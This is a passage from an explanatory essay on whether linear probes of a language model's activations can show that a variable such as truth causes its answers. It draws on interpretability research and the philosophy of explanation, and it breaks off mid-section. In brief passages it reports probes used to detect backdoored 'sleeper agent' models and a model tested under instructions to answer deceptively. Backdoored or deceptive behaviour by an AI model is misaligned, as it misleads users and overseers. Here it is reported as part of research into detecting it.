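# Whether linear probing can show that an internal variable explains a model's outputs

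## What a linear probe measures and what an explanation would need

Linear probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds partway through a computation. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it has computed at an intermediate stage, and trains a simple statistical model, the probe, to predict a property of each input from those numbers alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method while studying networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points in a system without changing it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea back to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

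Suppose a language model is asked whether the statement "The city of Paris is in France" is true or false, and it outputs "True". A probe applied to the model's internal state just before the answer also classifies the statement as true. Over many statements, the probe and the answer nearly always agree. The model may output "True" because something inside it represents the statement as true. But the probe and the answer would also agree if the probe were detecting an answer the model had already computed, so agreement alone does not show which explanation is correct.

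### How a language model turns text into an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. It first splits the input (X) into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, each vector has 2,560 entries.

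At this stage the vector for "bat" is the same in a text about caves as in a text about sport. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma 3 4B, and each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that if "baseball" came earlier, the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features and keep its sporting ones. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there:

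vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention result + feed-forward result

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, written h. Because layers add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum until something cancels it. An activation can therefore contain a lot of information that no later layer reads.

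After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The computation from tokens to scores is called a forward pass. For the Paris question, we can define the output (Y) as the score of "True" minus the score of "False", which is positive when the model makes "True" more probable than "False".

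### Building a probe

To build a truth probe, a researcher assembles true and false statements, runs the model on each one, and saves the activation at a chosen layer. Researchers usually save it at the final token, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final one can draw on the whole statement. The researcher then labels each saved activation with the variable of interest (V), here 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. These labels come from the researcher's knowledge of the world and do not depend on the model's answers.

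Next comes the fitting. The model's own weights stay frozen, and the only things that change are the probe's weights w, one for each entry of h, and a single number b. A logistic probe, the standard kind for a yes-or-no variable, has the form

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h. The function σ maps w·h + b to a value p between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that V is 1. For example, if an activation has two entries, h = (2, −1), and the probe has w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally good.

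The vector w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. This is why papers on the subject use the term "truth direction".

The last step is to test the probe on statements that were not used to fit it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical recipe, which trains on 70 percent of each dataset, tests on the other 30 percent, and leaves out b after subtracting the average activation. The test matters because a probe can have far more weights than training examples. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), for example, uses 85 prompts and activations with 2,560 entries. With that many weights, some choice of w will separate almost any labelling of the training prompts, even a random one, so only success on new prompts shows that the probe has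 found a pattern.

Two scores are common. Accuracy is the share of test statements for which p falls on the correct side of a cutoff, usually 0.5. AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher p than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe can have a high AUC and low accuracy. For example, if it outputs 0.9 for every true statement and 0.6 for every false one, its AUC is 1, but its accuracy on a balanced test set at the usual cutoff is only 50 percent. When V is a quantity, such as a running total, a regression probe predicts the number directly, without σ, and the usual score is R², the share of the variation in V that the prediction accounts for.

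These scores mean little on their own. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to an untrained network for reading handwritten digits, and the error fell from 8 percent on the raw input to 2 percent on the output of its randomly initialized layers, although the network had learned nothing. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore proposes comparing each score with a floor (what simple features of the input already predict) and a ceiling (what the complete input could predict). In one of its experiments, a network combined the results of several simulated studies. When the data changed in kind, R² for one internal quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the range between floor and ceiling, so the lower R² did not by itself indicate a damaged encoding. V counts as decodable when a probe predicts it better than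 an appropriate baseline does, which a high raw score does not guarantee.

### The variable and its encoding

Paris lies in France whether or not anyone runs the model. The later layers operate only on numbers, so if truth affects the answer, it does so through the part of the activation that varies with truth, which is the encoding of V. Philosophers similarly distinguish the content of a representation from the vehicle that carries it, and only the vehicle can have causal effects. "The model answered 'True' because the statement is true" is therefore shorthand for saying that the statement produces a certain pattern in h and the pattern produces the answer.

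A probe bears only on the first half of that story. As Alain and Bengio stress, a layer cannot add information about the input, but it can make that information easier to extract. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger only from the photograph. A successful linear probe shows that V is available in a form that one weighted sum can extract. This result is interesting because later layers might well extract V in a similar way. They need not, however, since the researcher fits the probe's w to labels without using the later layers.

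A more flexible probe can compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But they note that a powerful enough probe could in principle read the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of the game from its own training, and work out the board without relying on the model to compute it. A linear probe is far less able to do this, which is one reason to prefer it.

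### Decodable, used, explanatory

Three claims are easy to run together here. The weakest is that V is decodable, and a well-controlled probe can establish it. (The reverse inference is unsafe: a linear probe can fail because the model encodes V in some more complicated way.)

A stronger claim is that the model uses the encoding of V, meaning that changing the encoding while holding all else fixed would change the output. This claim is counterfactual, so the direct way to test it is to intervene by setting part of the activation to a chosen value and letting the computation continue.

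The gap between decoding and use shows up in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. The study broke the model's activations down into contributions from about 16,000 learned directions and ranked the directions in two ways: by how closely each aligns with the probe's w, and by how strongly the gap between the "True" and "False" scores responds to it. Only 12 directions appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Deleting directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent of answers, against 13 to 27 percent for directions that ranked high in both. Part of the mismatch comes from looking at w alone, because a direction can align with w and still contribute little on real statements. When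 the selection also accounted for how active each direction was, deleting the selected directions flipped 17.6 percent of answers.

The strongest claim is that V explains the output. This requires the model to use its encoding of V in a way that fits what V means. If altering the truth encoding made the model output "banana", the model would be using the encoding in the sense that it affects the output, but truth would still not explain why the model outputs "True" about Paris. The effect also has to be large enough. If the encoding changes the score of "True" only slightly and another pathway accounts for most of the score, the encoding explains little of the answer.

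Recent surveys place probing at the bottom of this scale. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) state in a section heading of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening. They consider probing adequate for some purposes, such as a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. A simple linear readout picked out the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99, which is enough for an alarm whether or not the model uses the direction that the detector reads.

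### Harding's criteria

The philosophy of cognitive science offers another way to state what a probe leaves out. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
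- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. A successful probe satisfies the information criterion. The use criterion requires an intervention that makes plausible probes for the property less certain, leaves probes for other properties roughly unchanged, and degrades the output in a way that makes sense given the property. For example, if a model is choosing between "is" and "are", removing information about singular and plural should push it towards an even split between the two. A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else.

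The misrepresentation criterion is meant to account for errors. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, supposedly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would edit the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, then check whether the model rates the sentence as more grammatical. If it does, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

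Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts close relatives of the first two criteria but rejects the third, because a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they line up its compass backwards, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. Truth probes provide a real example. Tiwari and colleagues ran their tests under an instruction to answer deceptively, and the model gave the factually correct answer only 40 percent of the time. A perfectly accurate encoding of truth could lead to a wrong answer under that instruction. Harding can reply that success is relative to the task, which here is to answer falsely. Yetman anticipates this reply and resists it, arguing that a representation should help explain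 behavior across many tasks.

On both accounts, the state must help cause the behavior, so their disagreement matters little to whether V explains Y. Information cannot be sufficient because, as Yetman points out, it is symmetric. If an activation carries information about V, then V carries exactly as much information about the activation.

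## Why prediction in both directions leaves explanation open

The symmetry that Yetman finds in information holds for the usual measures of association in general. The correlation between V and Y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and swapping V and Y changes neither quantity. Mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, has the formula

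I(V;Y) = Σ p(v,y) log₂ [ p(v,y) / (p(v) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Swapping the variables gives the same sum, so I(V;Y) = I(Y;V). A number that comes out the same both ways cannot show which variable explains the other.

Prediction can be more accurate in one direction than the other, but the difference doesn't show which variable causes the other. Suppose V is one of four equally common cities and Y is the country it lies in, with two cities in each of two countries. The city always identifies the country, but a guess at the city based on the country is right only half the time. This is because it takes two bits to specify one of four cities and only one bit to specify one of two countries. The accuracies would be the same whether someone picked a city at random and looked up its country, or picked a country at random and then picked one of its cities at random.

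### The flagpole and its shadow

Philosophers of science discussed this problem long before anyone probed a neural network. In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel gave an influential account in which we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and particular circumstances, thereby showing that it was to be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes the standard counterexample. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this calculation explains why the shadow is that long. We can also calculate the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same laws, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

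Sylvain Bromberger's original example used the Empire State Building. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018) added numbers to it in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*. The building is 1,454 feet high, and a ray of light from its tip meets Fifth Avenue at an angle of 60 degrees. Since the tangent of the angle equals height divided by distance, the ray lands 839.5 feet from the base. The same equation gives the height from the distance, but that calculation only measures the building and doesn't explain its height. Similarly, a probe can recover V from an activation very accurately even if the activation is only a by-product of whatever produces the output.

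Wesley Salmon added a case in which the prediction runs forward in time and still explains nothing. If a man regularly takes birth control pills, we can predict with certainty that he won't become pregnant, but he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. Salmon's diagnosis of both cases was that explaining an outcome means citing its causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, and the pills have no effect on whether a man becomes pregnant.

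Moving from deduction to statistics does not help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a statistical-relevance view of explanation, on which X explains Y if and only if P(Y | X) differs from P(Y). By Bayes' rule, this holds exactly when P(X | Y) differs from P(X), so on this simple version every explanation would also run backwards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast such explanations with the causal kind that, on their definition, mechanistic interpretability seeks. (Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs.)

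### What would happen under an intervention

Most work on this question now draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. The intervention must affect E, if at all, only through C. A causal explanation then consists of a true generalization linking C to E, the actual value of C, and an account of how E would have differed if C had taken other values, which answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

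This account resolves the flagpole puzzle, because sawing two feet off the pole shortens the shadow, while shortening the shadow, say by shining a lamp on its far end, doesn't change the pole. The account also excludes irrelevant facts. The strength of the electric field around a charged wire depends on the wire's charge density and shape, because changing either would change the field. The wire's color does not help explain the field, even if it reliably correlates with the charge in some collection of wires.

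Explanations of this kind come in degrees, because a generalization that holds over more interventions answers more questions and, other things being equal, explains more. Hooke's law correctly gives a spring's force over a range of extensions but fails if someone stretches the spring too far. Likewise, an encoding of truth might govern a model's answers to short factual statements but have no effect on its answers about fiction.

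Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply the account to networks. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. The relation has a direction, because intervening on Y doesn't change X when X causes Y. The test for whether a model uses an encoding is the same. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(Y | h = a) is the probability of an output among the runs in which the activation happened to equal a, and P(Y | do(h = a)) is its probability when a researcher sets the activation to a. A probing study estimates probabilities of the first kind, but whether the model uses an encoding depends on the second kind.

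### Two networks that a probe cannot tell apart

A small example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Let V be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let two networks each have an activation with two entries, h1 and h2.

In network A, h1 = V and h2 = r, where r is an unrelated cue that equals 1 on 5 percent of inputs. The output is Y = h1 XOR h2, so Y equals h1 when h2 is 0 and the opposite of h1 when h2 is 1.

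In network B, h1 = V again, but h2 = C, where C is a separate cue in the input that equals V on 95 percent of inputs. The output is Y = h2. For example, V could be whether a statement is true and C whether it sounds familiar, in a test set where most familiar statements are true.

A probe on h1 recovers V perfectly in both networks. In each network, V and Y are both 0 on 47.5 percent of inputs, both 1 on another 47.5 percent, and different on the remaining 5 percent. Because V and Y have the same joint distribution in the two networks, every measure of association between them is also the same. The correlation is 0.9, and the mutual information is 0.95 × log₂ 1.9 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.1, or about 0.71 bits.

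| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for V on h1 | 100% | 100% |
| Inputs on which V and Y agree | 95% | 95% |
| Mutual information between V and Y | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Probability that Y = 1 on inputs where h1 = 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability that Y = 1 when a researcher sets h1 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Inputs on which flipping h1 changes Y | 100% | 0% |

The networks differ only in the last two rows, and both require an intervention. The encoding of V helps produce every answer in A, but nothing in B uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

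With networks this small, a researcher could also tell A from B by recording h2. All four combinations of h1 and h2 occur in both networks, so a table of Y against the two entries would show each network's rule. This would not work in a real model, where an activation with 2,560 entries has far more possible combinations than any dataset could contain, and the entries vary together because they all depend on the same text.

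The example illustrates a general theorem. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) divide causal questions into three layers. Seeing covers associations, doing covers the effects of interventions, and imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. They prove that for almost all systems of causes, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one layer do not determine the answers to questions at a higher one, however much data there is. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but the length needed to answer every interventional question grows with the square of the system's size. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026)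 studies other cases that, like the two networks, are finite and deterministic, and in which models agree on every recorded history but differ under intervention.

Bareinboim and colleagues add an exception to the theorem in a footnote. Someone who knows the mechanisms themselves can compute any causal fact directly or simulate it. Researchers with access to a model's weights are in that position, since they can set an activation to any value and run the remaining layers. They can therefore learn causal facts about the network, but the theorem still limits what they can infer from recorded activations and outputs alone, which are all that a standard probing study uses.

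Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the three layers to a model that refuses some requests. They class a successful probe as seeing, which supports only the claim that refusal is decodable. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary, with verbs such as "encodes" used in more than one sense, and do not take it to show that the findings are unreliable.

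### Rival causal structures

Given a correlation between two things, either the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or they share a cause. Peter Railton's theory of explanation would count even this narrowing as partly explanatory, because it reduces uncertainty about the full causal story. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry objects that such a standard lets in far too much, since by the same reasoning the statement that an event had no cause would explain it. For a language model, at least four structures can lie behind an accurate probe and a matching output:

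- The encoding drives the output: input → encoding of V → output. This is the structure that "the model answered 'True' because the statement is true" suggests.
- The input drives both: encoding of V ← input → some other feature → output. Network B has this structure. Joshi and colleagues describe the same possibility for refusal, where an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both the activation and the decision to refuse.
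- The activation already holds the chosen output, and the probe reads V from that: input → chosen answer → output. If a model answers factual questions correctly 95 percent of the time, a probe that detected only the coming answer would score 95 percent as a truth probe.
- Earlier output tokens feed back into later activations: activation ← earlier output → later output. Suppose a model adds a list of numbers and writes down each partial sum. A probe may then recover the running total from a later activation because the total is already in the text, and the next output may depend on that text by a different path.

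When the input drives both the encoding of V and the output, the probe has found a real encoding that doesn't affect the output. When the activation holds the chosen answer, the probe has found something that does affect the output, but it is wrong to label it "truth". Changing that part of the activation would change the answer, so an intervention could appear to confirm that truth drives the output.

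The structures can also occur together. A model might combine a weak signal from its encoding of truth with a strong one from the familiarity of the wording. A correlation also cannot show how much of the output each signal accounts for, because the two rise and fall together across the test statements.

### What the order of layers settles

A network's architecture determines which way influence can flow. Each layer uses only what came before it, so within one forward pass the output cannot cause an earlier activation, just as a shadow cannot cause the flagpole. If h and Y are correlated, therefore, either h influences Y or the two share a cause.

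We cannot use the order of layers to decide between those two possibilities. Every activation and every output in a network depends on the input, so the input is always a possible common cause of a correlation between them.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, build this reasoning into a method. They take image features that people can understand, such as the color of a bird's wing feathers, and use patterns of statistical dependence to draw a causal graph linking them to a classifier's prediction. They assume that the prediction does not cause any of the features, but they still need three kinds of link: one for a feature that causes the prediction, one for a feature that merely shares an unmeasured cause with it, and one for cases where the data are consistent with either. The same ambiguity applies to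 a network's activations, although the method uses features of the image.

The order of layers also does not show that a probed variable came before the model's answer. The final score cannot affect an earlier layer, but the answer may be determined well before the last layer, and every layer from that point on can carry it. A probe at layer 20 of 34 may therefore be detecting an answer that the model has already computed.

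The rule applies only within a single forward pass. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The word "False" at one position cannot affect the activations that produced it, but it can affect every activation at later positions. A researcher who probes a long answer therefore has to keep track of position as well as layer.

### Rules from brain imaging

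Neuroscientists have long trained classifiers to read stimuli and actions from brain recordings, and they face the same problem with less access to the system they study. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions such models support. A decoding model predicts the experimental condition from brain activity, as a probe predicts V from an activation. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the condition, so the term refers to a statistical model, not to the encoding of V inside a network.

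A feature of brain activity is relevant in an encoding model if it varies with the condition when considered on its own, and in a decoding model if it improves the prediction of the condition once all the other recorded features are known.

Weichwald and colleagues then divide experiments by timing. In a stimulus-based experiment, the condition comes before the brain activity, as when a person hears a sound, and the researcher can choose it at random. In a response-based experiment, the brain activity comes first, as when a researcher predicts which hand a person is about to move. Nobody can assign the response at random, because the person produces it. The combined rules come out as follows:

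| Varies with the condition on its own | Improves prediction given the other features | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect of the stimulus | Not a direct cause of the response |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
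| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

"Direct" and "indirect" are relative to the features the researcher recorded. A researcher who has only a decoding model cannot draw a firm conclusion from either kind of experiment.

The combined rules can still be informative. Weichwald and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people while showing them instructions to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms in some higher areas of the cortex varied with the instruction but did not help predict it once the other features were known. The researchers concluded that the instruction affected those areas only through other processes in the cortex.

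The rules apply to a language model if we treat entries of the activation as features of brain activity, the input property V as the stimulus, and the output Y as the response. A truth probe is then a decoding model in a stimulus-based experiment, where we can't conclude anything about a particular entry from its relevance alone. Suppose one entry equals V + n, where n is unrelated noise, and a second entry equals n. The best probe has weights of 1 and −1, because subtracting the second entry from the first leaves exactly V. The second entry gets as large a weight as the first, although it contains no information about V on its own. Conversely, if two entries are copies of each other, a probe can give either one a weight of zero without losing accuracy. So the size of a probe's weights does not show which parts of an activation respond to V.

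When a researcher assigns a stimulus at random and an entry varies with it, the rules do allow the firm conclusion that the entry is an effect of the stimulus. This conclusion is less informative for probes, because a researcher can choose statements at random but cannot change a statement's truth without changing something else. Replacing "France" with "Germany" in "The city of Paris is in France" makes the statement false, but it also changes a word and makes the sentence less familiar. The experiment shows that the activation responds to the statement, which was never in doubt. Further controls are needed to show that it responds to truth and not to something that changes along with truth.

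The rules support even weaker conclusions about the output side. In a response-based experiment, they let a researcher exclude causes but never confirm one. An entry that correlates with Y may cause Y or share a cause with it, and recording more features does not remove the ambiguity unless the researcher can assume that the recorded features include every common cause.

The assumption that all the relevant causes have been recorded is unrealistic for a brain but almost reasonable for a transformer. A researcher can in principle record them all there, because the activations at one layer, taken at every token position, determine everything the later layers compute. The harder assumption for a transformer is faithfulness, which the rules also depend on. It means that two variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure requires it, so causal effects never cancel out by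 coincidence.

The rules are right about network B but wrong about network A. In network B, h1 correlates with Y but adds nothing to the prediction once h2 is known, so the rules correctly conclude that h1 is not a direct cause of the output. In network A, h2 is independent of Y, because V is a fair coin and flipping a fair coin leaves it fair. The rules therefore classify h2 as context, not a cause, even though flipping h2 changes the output on every input. Faithfulness fails because the effects of h2 under the two values of V cancel exactly. Exact cancellation may be rare in trained models, but network A shows that a correlation of zero is no more conclusive about causes than a correlation of 0.9.

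### Explanations that are not causal

All of this assumes that an explanation of an output has to be causal, and some philosophers would object. Nobody can divide 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3, and this explanation need not mention a cause. Another standard example is Euler's proof that no walk through the old city of Königsberg could cross every bridge exactly once. The proof depends on how the bridges connect the parts of the city, not on the route a walker tries.

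Khalifa and colleagues use a mathematical explanation to argue that causation is not the source of explanatory asymmetry. At any moment, some two points on exactly opposite sides of the equator have the same temperature. If the temperature at one point minus the temperature at the opposite point is positive, then the same subtraction starting from the opposite point is negative. Because temperature varies continuously along the equator, the difference must be zero somewhere in between. The mathematics explains the matching temperatures and not the other way around, so the explanation has a direction even though it cites no causes. Khalifa and colleagues propose that this direction comes from inference, and that A explains B only if the inference from A to B holds up where all its rivals fail. They grant that some of the hardest cases still require causal concepts.

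The philosopher Michael Strevens replies that such explanations are causal, because the mathematics represents limits on what causal processes can do. His reply fits the bridges example better than the strawberries example. Woodward's account allows for explanations that are not causal, so it does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

Some facts about networks seem to have explanations of this sort. No linear probe can read Y perfectly from the activation of network A. A perfect probe would need weights w1 and w2 and a constant b such that b and w1 + w2 + b are both negative, while w1 + b and w2 + b are both positive. Each pair sums to w1 + w2 + 2b, which would then have to be both negative and positive. This contradiction explains why every linear probe fails, and no experiment on the network would add to the explanation.

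Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish causal-mechanistic explanations from explanations by purpose. Suppose training rewarded network B for matching V, and the network came to rely on C because C was a good substitute for V. Then V would help explain why the network has its present design, but this wouldn't show that the encoding of V in h1 contributes to any particular answer.

The claim that V explains Y is usually a different kind of claim from the theorem about probes. It concerns why the model output "True" rather than "False" when it could have output either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal approaches, causal explanations characteristically address which of several possible outcomes occurred, while the mathematical examples tend to explain why something is possible or impossible. Describing truth as a step in the model's computation would still require causal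 evidence, because on Woodward's account, an explanation that traces an output to a computation is causal if it correctly describes how the output would vary under interventions.

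## How far better-controlled probing can go without intervening

A researcher who only observes a model can do much better than report a high probe score. The score might be high because the probe learned V during its own training, because any network with the same architecture would make V readable, because the probe detects something correlated with V, or because it detects the model's upcoming answer. These explanations predict different scores when the researcher changes the labels, the network or the test inputs, so comparing the scores can rule some of them out.

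### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task by assigning a random tag to every distinct word, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. The paper defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

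A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe can memorize almost any labelling of words, so its similar accuracy on the real tags reveals less about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy.

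Researchers still use this idea to control for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

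Success on a control task's random labels doesn't depend on the probe alone. Each random tag is determined by the word it belongs to, and activations usually contain the word's identity, which helps the probe predict the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem when its own probing method reached 74.48 percent on random tags. That method was the worst in the comparison by selectivity, although another test had supported the opposite conclusion.

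A more serious problem is that selectivity rules out only memorization. If most familiar statements in a test set are true, a probe that detects familiarity will do well on truth labels and badly on random labels. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property, but this probe would have high selectivity without detecting truth.

### A control with the same structure as the real task

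In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) replaced random labels with labels from a different but equally orderly world. They trained a language model on a million short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training example contained the program and the grid before and after it ran, but not the grids in between. They then probed for the robot's position, its direction, and whether it was facing a rock at each intermediate step.

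As with Othello-GPT, a probe could cheat by learning the rules and running the program itself. To measure this, Jin and Rinard relabelled the data under swapped rules, so that, for example, "turn right" made the robot turn left. Running a program is equally hard under either set of rules. A probe that did all the work itself should therefore do equally well on both sets of labels, and any advantage for the real rules must come from what the model learned:

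model's contribution = accuracy under the real rules − accuracy under the swapped rules

This changed the ranking of the results. For steps 6 to 10, which appeared in the model's training as final grids, a probe with one hidden layer was about 48 percent accurate, and the model's contribution was about 12 points. For earlier and later steps, accuracy was higher, at about 52 percent, but the contribution was only about 4 points. Linear probes were less accurate but also showed a positive contribution.

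This is causal evidence that the training data affects what the model represents, but it leaves open whether the represented grid affects the program that the model writes. The method also requires a plausible alternative world. Jin and Rinard point out that nobody can say what English text would look like if "dog" were an adjective.

### Random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with the language model BERT. After they replaced its weights with random numbers, a probe could still predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

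They propose training the same probe on many randomized copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (number of random networks + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5 percent level. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer passed this test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

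The right comparison depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe found any pattern, and randomizing the model's weights tests whether the model's training contributed to it. Méloux and colleagues also mention rotating the activations at random, but this would be useless for a linear probe, because training the probe on the rotated activations can rotate the probe's weights to match and produce the same score.

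None of these comparisons tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. In the earlier two-network example, network B's unused encoding could pass all of them. A model can also rely on information that fails the comparison with a random network, such as a word's identity, which may be just as easy to read from the random network.

### What the activation adds

Random networks do well because the input already determines V, and scrambling the input does not necessarily destroy the information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this observation into a theorem. Because a model computes its activations from the input alone, the activations cannot contain more information about V than the input does:

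I(V; h) ≤ I(V; X)

If no two inputs ever produce the same activations, someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the input. The same inequality then holds in reverse, so the two quantities are equal. The assumption is mild, since an exact match between two long vectors of real numbers would be an extraordinary coincidence. (Here h stands for the activations at all positions together.)

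A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues also argue that researchers estimating information should use the most powerful probe available, because a weaker one underestimates it. This contradicts the usual advice to prefer simple probes. Even with powerful probes, they found that BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages. In English, the fixed vectors reduced uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23.

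Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that probing should measure usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. They reject total information as a measure because it ignores how easily a probe can extract the information, a point Alain and Bengio's photograph of a lion also illustrates. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe, so whatever the probe memorizes adds to the total.

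Conditional probing measures what an activation adds to a baseline B. The researcher trains one probe on B and h together and another on B with zeros in place of h:

gain = score with (B, h) − score with (B, 0)

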